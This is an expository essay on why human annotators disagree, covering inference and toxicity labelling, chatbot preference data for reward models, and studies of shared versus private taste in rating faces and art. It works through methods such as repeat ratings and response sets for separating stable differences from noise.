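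If a pair has one right position on the slider and raters miss it only by accident, their ratings should form a single bell curve around it. A harder pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could contain several. They then compared how probable each model made the ten ratings they had set aside. Using separate ratings matters because a more flexible model will nearly always fit the ratings it was built from, accidents included.

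Suppose half the raters put the rescaled slider near −1 and half put it near +1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. The best-fitting single normal curve peaks at 0, where almost nobody put the slider. It gives a new rating of +1 a probability density of about 0.24, while a mixture of two normal curves gives it 0.66.

The mixture had no advantage on most of the real pairs, so those pairs had something like a consensus answer. But on 20% of the real pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. When the mixture used extra curves, they generally helped predict the unseen ratings. More than two sizeable curves were rare. In one of the split pairs, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful, and in another, about whether "confessing that" something happened implies that it did.

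Raters might disagree because isolated sentences leave out background, which each rater fills in differently. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski built a separate set of items by taking sentences from Wikipedia and replacing one word in each with a related one. Some raters compared only the two words, some compared the two sentences, and some read the whole original paragraph before judging the altered sentence.

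| What raters saw | Variance of ratings | Gain from allowing several curves (log likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Raters disagreed more when they had more context. For example, when they saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly agreed that one may or may not imply the other. Given a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, the larger group moved towards "false" and a smaller group stayed near "undecided".

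Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory because longer passages are more tiring, and tired raters' answers vary more. They argue that random variation should widen the spread of ratings without creating a second peak. But the gain from allowing several curves was not significantly larger for paragraphs than for sentences, so the extra variance at that step may well come from fatigue. The raters also saw whatever text surrounded the sentence, which might not contain the fact needed to settle the question. For example, it would help to know whether the person with the parachute had jumped out of a burning plane, but the surrounding paragraph might only describe the sunrise.

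### What a repeatable split leaves open

Testing on unseen ratings rules out chance as the cause of a second peak, but not error. The unseen ratings came from similar people with the same instructions and the same slider, so anything that regularly misleads some raters will mislead some of the new ones too. Another sample from the Guatemalan town would probably have split over polio in a similar way, although only one side was right.

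The instructions can also produce two clusters. The raters had to say how *likely* the second sentence was, but they learned from one of the examples to use the middle of the slider when the first sentence gives no information. Two raters can understand the sentences in the same way, both thinking that the person with the parachute is probably falling to safety, and still use the slider differently. One puts it well to the right because that is likely, and the other leaves it near the middle because nothing in the sentence establishes it.

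Because a slider stops at both ends, ratings can pile up against one end and trail off towards the middle. Two bell curves will describe that lopsided shape better than one, even if there is no second group of raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski print examples that do have two clear peaks, but they do not count how many of the 20% look like that.

Nie and colleagues gave people three options instead of a slider: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items are sentence pairs, and the rest ask which of two events better explains a short story. They chose sentence pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed, so the dataset can't show how common disagreement is. They also screened raters throughout with easy pairs that had near-unanimous answers, and blocked anyone who got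 fewer than 75% right.

Some of the original disagreements almost disappeared. In one pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said "true" and two said "undecided", but 93 of the 100 new raters said "undecided". Training may explain part of the change, because Nie and colleagues corrected the new raters' mistakes on the easy pairs. The majority answer changed on 25% of the pairs from one source dataset and 32% of those from another, so a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of what most people would say.

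Other splits lasted. Nie and colleagues took 200 items from each of their three source datasets and collected another 100 labels per item from new people. On a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no labels in common), the distance between the old and new sets of labels was between 0.04 and 0.07. A near-even split can therefore be a stable fact about a population of readers, which further labels would measure more precisely but not explain.

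### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI. They were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they read all 1,933 anonymised explanations, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

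Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. If at least one of them does, the label stands, whatever the other annotators think. A pair can therefore keep two or three labels, which they treat as legitimate variation.

In one pair, the first sentence says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness and futility, and the second says that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator answered "true", because savouring implies delight. Two answered "undecided", and the fourth answered "false", explaining that to savour something means to understand it, not to enjoy it. On the second look, the fourth annotator rejected that explanation, so "false" counted as an error. One of the two who had answered "undecided" switched to "true". That left two people who accepted only the argument for "true" and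 two who accepted only the arguments for "undecided".

Across the dataset, the annotators still accepted 89% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels they had given to the 500 pairs, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 without the labels that their own annotators later rejected. It reached 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Deleting labels that other people reject is bound to raise agreement, so the rise to 0.50 is more informative than the rise to 0.69. But the annotators had read one another's reasons by then, so some may have been persuaded, as in a discussion.

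A rare label is not necessarily an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI raters had chosen them, and 35 of the bottom 100 were errors, compared with the 15 expected from picking at random. But at least one annotator still defended most of the rare labels. When the labels were ranked instead by how few of the other annotators' judgments supported them, 47 of the bottom 100 were errors.

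The method can miss errors, because an annotator who sincerely misunderstands a word will keep defending the label. It can also count too much as variation. In another pair, Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head", and the question is whether Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators answered "true", and one of them also answered "undecided", because "his" might refer to another man. On the second look, they had to judge whether each explanation made sense, not which label was best, and all three accepted both explanations. By the method's definition, both labels are valid. But anyone who accepts that the head may belong to someone else should arguably answer "undecided". "True" would then be a misreading, and the second look gave the annotators no reason to withdraw it.

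### A diagnostic for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues used the same judgments to ask whether the task as a whole behaves as if each item had one right answer or as if each annotator had his or her own. They modelled the probability that a judge accepts a labeller's explanation. On the log-odds scale,

acceptance = average + labeller + judge + item + pairing.

The labeller term is high for people whose explanations others tend to accept, and the judge term is high for people who accept most of the explanations they read. The item term is low for sentence pairs on which judges tend to reject everyone's explanations. The pairing term captures how much more or less often a particular judge accepts a particular labeller's explanations than their separate tendencies would predict. The model estimates how much each term varies.

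The item term should vary far more than the others if there is one truth and some items are hard, but far less than the labeller and pairing terms if each annotator has a separate truth. On average, a judge accepted an explanation about 90% of the time. For each term, the third column below shows the acceptance rate when that term is one standard deviation below average and the others are at their average.

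| Term | Standard deviation | Acceptance rate | Expected with one truth | Expected with individual truths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.08 | 76% | small | can be large |
| Item | 0.97 | 78% | by far the largest | small |
| Pairing | 0.48 | 86% | small | large |
| Labeller | 0.13 | 89% | small | large |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their own criteria do not support this. Squaring the standard deviations gives an item variance of 0.94, about four times the pairing variance of 0.23, and a labeller variance close to zero. The results do not fit the profile for one truth either, because the judges differ so much. But judges can differ in this way just because some are stricter about what "makes sense", even if they share the same idea of the right answer. The results look to me more like a mixture, explained mostly by hard items and differences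 in strictness.

The pairing term is the best evidence for individual truths, but with four annotators it is estimated from only 16 pairings, and in four of those the annotator is judging his or her own explanations. If people judge their own reasoning more leniently than other people's, the pairing term will vary even when everyone has the same standard. The judge term is also estimated from only four people. Even if we could observe their strictness exactly, four values with a standard deviation of 1.08 would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.6 to 4.

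Chew and colleagues also modelled how often annotators rejected their own explanations. Rejection varied a great deal between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They take this as further support for individual truths, but some people may just be more self-critical than others.

They caution that variation between pairings "does not, by itself, prove epistemic pluralism", because two annotators may agree with each other for bad reasons. For example, both might rely too much on whether the two sentences share words, or one pair of annotators might know something the other pair does not. They describe the diagnostic as evidence towards legitimate variation and recommend repeating it with more raters and other tasks.

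### Disagreements that raters sort for themselves

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators directly why they disagreed. Three annotators described what each Reddit comment, in one of six languages, implied about a person or group. They chose the main toxic implication, then answered questions about it, including whom it concerned and whether it was about the person's behaviour, nature or situation. Agreement was often poor. For English, kappa on the kind of implication was 0.06, barely above chance.

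The English annotators then reviewed 47 comments and classified each difference. Some differences were errors, and others were between compatible answers. For instance, one annotator had written that the Belgian police behaved badly, and another that they behaved badly compared with the protesters. A third category covered readings that the other annotators did not share but recognised as valid. The annotators recorded the rest as irreconcilable.

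On any single question, purely irreconcilable disagreements made up between 0% and 9% of the comments. For whole implications, a difference on any one question counts as a difference. The annotators had given identical descriptions of only 4% of the comments. Another 6% differed only because of errors, 32% had compatible descriptions (sometimes after an error was corrected), and 36% had different but valid readings. The remaining 22% involved at least some irreconcilable disagreement. One of these comments proposed putting Antifa, a left-wing movement, and the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in the same jail cell to fight it out. The annotators could not agree whether the commenter was wishing harm on one group, wishing harm on both, or accusing both of bad behaviour.

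Much of the original disagreement came from the instructions, since people asked to choose the "main" implication of a comment will often choose different ones. The low kappa was therefore a poor measure of how subjective the comments were. The reclassification is harder to generalise from. Schouten and colleagues restricted it to comments on which the annotators had agreed about the first four questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. That left 47 of 499 comments and probably excluded many of the worst disagreements. The annotators were also judging their own answers, partly through discussion, and colleagues may be generous about calling each other's readings valid.

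### Variation as information, and the errors inside it

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in the 2010s that disagreement between annotators is informative because it shows which items are vague or ambiguous. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term *human label variation* for disagreement that has valid reasons. *Perspectivism*, a related approach to subjective tasks, keeps the different labels instead of reducing them to one official answer.

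The original dataset gives "true" as the answer for the parachute pair, so a system that says "undecided" is marked wrong even though half of readers agree with it. When Nie and colleagues tested the language models of 2020, accuracy was around 90% on the items with the most human agreement and about 50% on those with the least. Developers who tried to close that gap would have been training their systems to guess which side of a narrow vote had won. Nie and colleagues, like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, recommend testing whether a system can predict the full spread of human answers instead. That question has a right answer, because even though it may be unsettled whether the person is falling to safety, a definite share of readers would infer it, and a survey can measure that share.

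The reply is that some of the answers in a spread are mistakes, so a system that learned to reproduce the spread exactly would also learn how often people misunderstand "savor". Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who include Plank, see no conflict between removing errors and keeping variation, and their method does both. The remaining disagreement is over whether to keep labels that somebody sincerely defends and others think are plainly wrong. A perspectivist will usually want to keep them. That seems right for the two readings of "savor", but if the question were whether polio is contagious, keeping every defended label would preserve a false answer.

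Collecting explanations from a few annotators takes about as much labour as collecting 100 labels without them. The four VariErr annotators spent about 41 hours each on 500 pairs, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. The ChaosNLI raters typically took 13 seconds to label a pair of the same kind, so 100 labels took about 22 minutes. A developer can use that time to measure precisely how readers split or to learn which of their own answers a few careful readers would take back.

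## Choosing between two chatbot answers: telling unsteady raters from raters who differ

The VariErr annotators had a chance to take back their own judgments, but people who compare chatbot answers for AI developers rarely do. A rater typically reads a prompt (what a user typed) and two answers to it, then picks the better one. If half the raters pick each answer, the developer can't tell whether raters have different tastes or whether the same rater would choose differently on another day.

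### How choices become a reward

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, put the usual training procedure into equations. The model that learns to predict raters' choices is called a *reward model*, and it gives every answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Under the formula, two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer with a one-point lead should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for which rater is choosing, so if 60% of choices favor A, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, whether 60% of raters always pick A or every rater picks A 60% of the time.

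The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise the average of

*r*(answer) − β ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave the answer before this training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Suppose the chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. The optimum multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, so the chatbot gives A 98% of the time. That is a good result if the other 40% of choices were slips. If they came from people who wanted something else, those people will almost never get it.

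Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority vote before training, which makes a three-to-two vote look the same as a unanimous one.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets whose builders had previously published only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

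A pair counted as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories:

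| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
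| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. One ambiguous prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the chatbot introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, and in the other it displayed the command prompt that a real server would show.

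Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' "individual predilections" and not from mistakes. The researchers' categories only partly support this, because they describe how the answers differ. If one answer has 356 words and the other has 53, length may plausibly have caused the split. But raters might have settled tastes in length, or they might like detail one day and be impatient with it the next. Three of the researchers also independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and they agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6).

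The reward models did not separate divided pairs from agreed ones very well. Zhang and colleagues trained one type, which predicts helpfulness scores directly, on HelpSteer2's combined labels. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. Bradley–Terry models also predicted clear winners in divided pairs, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's.

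Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. These models were better at telling pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed about. A developer could use them to find where people disagree, but not why.

### What one choice per rater can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out mathematically which explanations of a split different kinds of feedback can separate. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Each rater has an average choice *m*, which is the average score we would get by putting the same question to that rater many times, with each answer independent of the others. A rater who always picks A has an *m* of 1, and one who picks A 70% of the time has an *m* of 0.4. Three quantities then describe the raters as a group:

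- μ is the average of *m* across raters, or the overall preference for A.
- τ is the variance of *m* across raters. This is the stable component of their disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues call it "persistent disagreement", although the raters need not have discussed or reconsidered anything.
- α is the average probability that a rater has no strict preference, perhaps because the answers seem tied or impossible to compare.

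In the model, a rater who must choose but has no strict preference tosses a fair coin. The share of raters who choose A is therefore (1 + μ)/2, so we can learn only μ from one anonymous choice per rater.

Suppose 70% choose A, which makes μ 0.4. Three different groups of raters could produce the same data. In the first, 70% of raters always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. In the second, every rater picks A 70% of the time. In the third, 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin, so half of them also pick A, which brings the total to 70%.

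Saravanan and colleagues also found the exact limits of this uncertainty:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The first limit holds because raters without a preference contribute nothing to μ on average. The second holds because a rater who has no preference with probability *a* can have an *m* of at most 1 − *a* in either direction, so *m*² is also at most 1 − *a*. The average of *m*² is μ² + τ, so μ² + τ can't exceed 1 − α. Every combination within these limits is possible. With 70% choosing A, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

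Adding raters does not help tell two explanations apart if both predict the same choices. Any test based on those choices will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

### Asking the same rater twice

Asking raters the same question more than once can distinguish unsteady raters from raters who differ from each other. If one answer is scored as +1 and the other as −1, the product of two choices is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't. The probability that two choices disagree is therefore (1 − the average product)/2.

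Two different raters choose independently, so their average product is μ × μ, and

disagreement between different raters = (1 − μ²)/2.

If the same rater answers twice, the average product for that rater is *m* × *m*. Averaged over all raters, this is μ² + τ, so

disagreement of a rater with himself or herself = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves τ/2. The stable component is twice the amount by which disagreement between raters exceeds disagreement within them.

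When the vote is evenly split, two different raters disagree 50% of the time. The table shows four groups that would all produce that vote:

| Raters | Same rater disagrees | Stable component τ | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes at random | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and everyone tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Two equal camps, each picking its favourite about 95% of the time | 10% | 0.8 | 0% |
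| Two equal camps, each always picking its favourite | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The first two groups look the same even when raters answer twice. Only an option to abstain separates them, because the share who abstain is α. A developer still needs repeats to tell the first group from the last, since neither would ever abstain. Estimating all three quantities therefore requires both repeats and an option to abstain.

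Even μ can be wrong if raters without a preference tend to pick one side. Suppose half the raters have no preference and the rest are evenly divided. If those without a preference pick the answer on the left 80% of the time, that answer will get 65% of the votes, although no more raters prefer it than the other. When raters answer twice, those with different habits for breaking ties, such as always picking the left answer or always picking the longer one, could also look like camps with different tastes. An abstain button would help with both problems if raters use it when they have no preference and not just to skip difficult pairs.

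### How steady raters are in practice

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks and label them again two weeks later. The tasks used existing text datasets, not pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed a lot. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of disagreement between raters that remains after subtracting raters' disagreement with themselves.

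| Task | Different raters agree | Same rater agrees | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |

(The subtraction also works for tasks with three options, though the result is then a sum of variances over the options.)

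The workers changed about a quarter of their labels. On the offensive-language task, two different raters disagreed 31.7% of the time, and a single rater disagreed with their own earlier label 25.6% of the time, so stable differences between raters account for only the remaining 6.1 percentage points. With so few raters and items, the smaller gaps could partly be due to chance. Still, a developer who treated every disagreement on these items as a difference in viewpoint would have been wrong most of the time.

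Abercrombie and colleagues had expected an item to be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but were each consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if both agreement and consistency were low. They asked two researchers to classify the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the classifications did not significantly predict either agreement between raters or each rater's consistency. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The experiment therefore didn't validate the scheme, although the classifications may have been at fault.

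If the second round comes too soon after the first, raters may remember their first answers. Suppose the vote is evenly split and everyone's preference changes at random, but half the raters remember their first choice and repeat it. Raters' disagreement with their own first answers falls from 50% to 25%, and the estimated stable component rises from 0 to 0.5. Most of the 56 publications either repeated items within a single session or didn't give enough detail to work out the interval. If the second round comes too late, some raters will have changed their minds, and their new views will look like unsteadiness. Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

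### A steady rater can repeat a mistake

Raters can also be consistent and wrong. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a mathematical group, and one of the chatbot's answers recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know this might well prefer that answer today and again in two weeks. If half the raters know the mathematics and half don't, the stable component could be close to 1, even though only one side is right. Saravanan and colleagues say that a stable difference may reflect lasting values, different scoring rules or different readings of the task.

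Raters may read the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each rater will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. They might even agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. A clearer question might then remove the disagreement altogether.

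### Answers with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue mainly that many ratings don't express a preference the rater had before being asked. They draw on two findings from the behavioural sciences. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. This suggested that many had no opinion to report, and such answers are now called *non-attitudes*. Later work on *constructed preferences* found that people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

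Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in AI training data, using PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of these the scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the same polite reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings were more than 15 points apart.

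They also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given the same exchange clearly different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, based largely on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with.

The distinction affects what we should call noise. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. If the rater would stand by both reactions, neither score is a mistake or an accident, though the difference would count as instability in Saravanan and colleagues' model. The scores may still be useful, because someone who prefers A 75%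 of the time has a weak preference for A, whereas a rater who scores a greeting at random gives the developer no information.

Unsteady ratings don't always cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The scale may explain part of the gap in scores, since someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

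### When a rater accepts more than one answer

A rater may also have a settled view that two labels are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced choice*, where raters must select one option, with a *response set*, where they select every option they consider reasonable. The paper is about checking AI systems that rate other AI systems' output, but the problem applies equally to human ratings.

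Suppose 100 people judge whether a comment is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, ten think only "no" is, and fifty accept both. When everyone has to pick one answer, the vote is 50 to 50 if four-fifths of those fifty choose "no", and 80 to 20 for "yes" if four-fifths choose "yes". In both cases, the same 90 people accept "yes" and the same 60 accept "no".

Guerdan and colleagues' model includes three sources of variation in the votes: differences in which options people would accept after careful thought, lapses of attention, and the way people pick when they accept several options. A developer can't tell these apart from the votes alone. Asking raters for response sets, meaning every option they would accept, removes the third source. Adding a "maybe" option can do the same if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Lapses of attention would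 remain, so a developer would still need to give raters some of the same comparisons twice.

### Average, personalise or ask again

Saravanan and colleagues turn their three quantities into a rule for handling a pair of answers that divides raters. If many raters have no strict preference, the developer should ask for more feedback or leave the pair undecided. If most do have a preference and the stable component is large, the developer should personalise, giving different users different answers. If few raters lack a preference and the stable component is small, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise and average it out.

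The researchers tested the rule on 360 simulated comparisons, split equally among the three responses. With only anonymous choices, the rule did about as well as chance. Adding repeats let it identify the comparisons that called for personalising, and adding abstention let it identify those that called for more feedback, but it needed both to recover all three groups reliably. All of the paper's validation used simulated raters who behaved exactly as the theory assumes, with independent answers and fair coin flips, and the researchers did not train a reward model.

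Real datasets would also need many more ratings. MultiPref has only four raters per pair. Even if 64 people each judged a pair twice, the standard error of the stable component could be about 0.12, close to the 0.15 threshold the simulations used for personalising. A developer could more realistically repeat a sample of questions and estimate the average stable component for a type of pair, such as those that differ mainly in length.

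When the stable component is large for length, personalising seems reasonable, since people who like short answers can have them without making anyone else's answers worse. Personalising answers to the question about group generators would give some users the wrong algorithm because they find it convincing. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to check the answers for errors before deciding to personalise.

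When a prompt is ambiguous, the chatbot can also ask the user what it means. A chatbot told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, for example, could ask what kind of pretending the user wants. But developers who use AI systems as judges may end up discouraging such questions. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, and sometimes mark a chatbot down for asking what an ambiguous prompt means.

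## Faces, paintings and wine: how much of taste is shared

Asking raters the same question twice works for scores on a scale as well as for choices between two answers. Psychologists have used the method to study beauty. Most researchers had written that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, contrary to the proverb that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that nobody had the data to settle the question, which requires people to rate the same faces more than once.

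### What one rating contains

One person's score for one face partly reflects how attractive people in general find the face, which Hönekopp calls *shared taste*. It may also reflect the rater's own standards, or *private taste*, which make her differ from other people in the same way each time she rates the face. The rest is *occasion-to-occasion variation*, caused by things like a passing mood or a slip of the finger.

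In Hönekopp's example, three faces have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and Anne rates them 3, 4 and 7. If she has rated them only once, we can't know whether she especially likes the third face or the 7 was an accident. If she gives it another 7 a week later, the rating more likely reflects her taste.

We can divide up the variance of a whole set of ratings in the same way. Suppose that shared taste accounts for 0.3 of the variance, private taste 0.3, and occasion-to-occasion variation 0.4. (We ignore for now that some people give higher scores to everything.) Two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, because only shared taste contributes to both. One rater's scores from two sessions correlate at 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because private taste contributes to both as well. Half of the repeatable variation (0.3/0.6) is therefore shared.

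Without a second session, private taste would be as hard to tell apart from chance variation as it is in single choices between chatbot answers. Hönekopp imagines a case in which the correlation is 0.4 both between two raters and between one rater's two sessions. Any two of these raters would seem to disagree a good deal, but each would be just as inconsistent with their own earlier ratings, so none of the disagreement would come from private taste.

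A correlation of 0.3 between two raters is weak agreement. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the two raters will put a random pair of faces in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rater whose own ratings correlate at 0.6 between sessions will repeat her order about 70% of the time.

### Why averages look so reliable

Researchers on attractiveness usually average the ratings of each face and report how reliable the averages are. For *k* raters whose ratings have an average correlation of *r* with each other, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

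reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 30 raters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 9 / 9.7, or 0.93. If another 30 people rated the same faces, their averages should have a correlation of about 0.93 with the original ones. Private tastes and accidents mostly cancel out, like the errors in the guesses about Galton's ox, while shared taste affects every rating in the same direction. In a starker example from Hönekopp, 80 raters have a correlation of only 0.10 with each other, but their averages still have a reliability of 0.90. Researchers usually report this reliability as *Cronbach's alpha*, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha and is a poor measure of how well two individuals agree.

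High reliability shows that researchers have measured the average well, but individuals' ratings may still differ greatly from it. In the example with 30 raters, one more person's ratings would correlate with the average at only about 0.53. Almost all research on perception and judgment still draws its conclusions from groups, according to *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2025). Developers who average many people's ratings of an AI system's output could also overlook these individual differences. Their averages might hardly change with a new group of raters, even though many users would rank the outputs differently.

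### Faces and abstract paintings

Hönekopp ran three experiments in Germany. Participants first saw each face for two seconds to get used to the range, then rated each one from 1 to 7. A week later they repeated this with the faces in a new order. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues followed this procedure with 95 women in Vienna, who rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings. The table includes only the women told to follow their own taste, about half of the total.

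| What people rated | Shared taste | Private taste | Rater's own average | Not repeatable | Private part of repeatable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white faces (Hönekopp) | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 49% (57%) |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces (Hönekopp) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% | 56% (65%) |
| 54 white faces (Hönekopp) | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 44% (57%) |
| 100 white male faces (Leder and colleagues) | 44.7% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 36% (44%) |
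| 100 abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 15.9% | 46.5% | 13.2% | 22.6% | 74% (79%) |

Small differences between sessions make up the rest of each row. The bracketed figures in the last column also count raters' averages as private taste.

In Hönekopp's experiments, private and shared taste were about equally important in judgments of faces. For abstract paintings, private taste accounted for roughly three times as much of the variance as shared taste. Careless rating doesn't explain the difference, because the women's repeat ratings were almost as consistent for paintings (a correlation of 0.71) as for faces (0.80).

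The column for raters' own averages is harder to interpret. In Hönekopp's example, a rater gives 1, 2 and 3 to the faces that other people rate 3, 4 and 5. She puts them in the same order as everyone else, so she may just be a harsh grader, or she may really like all three faces less. Hönekopp found some evidence that differences in raters' averages partly reflect how much they like the faces. People who gave higher ratings on average also tended to look at the faces for longer, although the correlations were weak (0.23 to 0.31).

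### The estimate depends on what people rate

Hönekopp also divided each set of faces into two halves, one with middling average ratings and one with the highest and lowest. Private taste made up 84% of repeatable taste for the middling faces and 35% for the others. Private variance was nearly the same in both halves (0.64 and 0.68), but shared variance was 0.13 for the middling faces and 1.26 for the others. Private taste made up more of the total for the middling faces because people had less to agree on, like Artstein's guessers when they had to guess the weights of only elephants or only mice. Splitting the faces by their average ratings was bound to have this effect, but it means that no single percentage describes how much of taste is shared.

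Something similar may happen when people compare chatbot answers. As chatbots improve and obviously bad answers become rare, raters will have fewer easy cases to agree on. Private taste would then account for more of the variation in their ratings, even if nobody's taste has changed.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that participants agreed much more about faces and natural landscapes than about artworks or building interiors and exteriors. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) gives the agreement as 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. Participants' own judgments were about equally consistent for every kind of image. The pattern also didn't depend on how they used a rating scale. According to *Beautiful nature* (Max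 Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), the researchers had people press keys rapidly to keep an image on the screen, and agreement in how much effort they made followed the same order.

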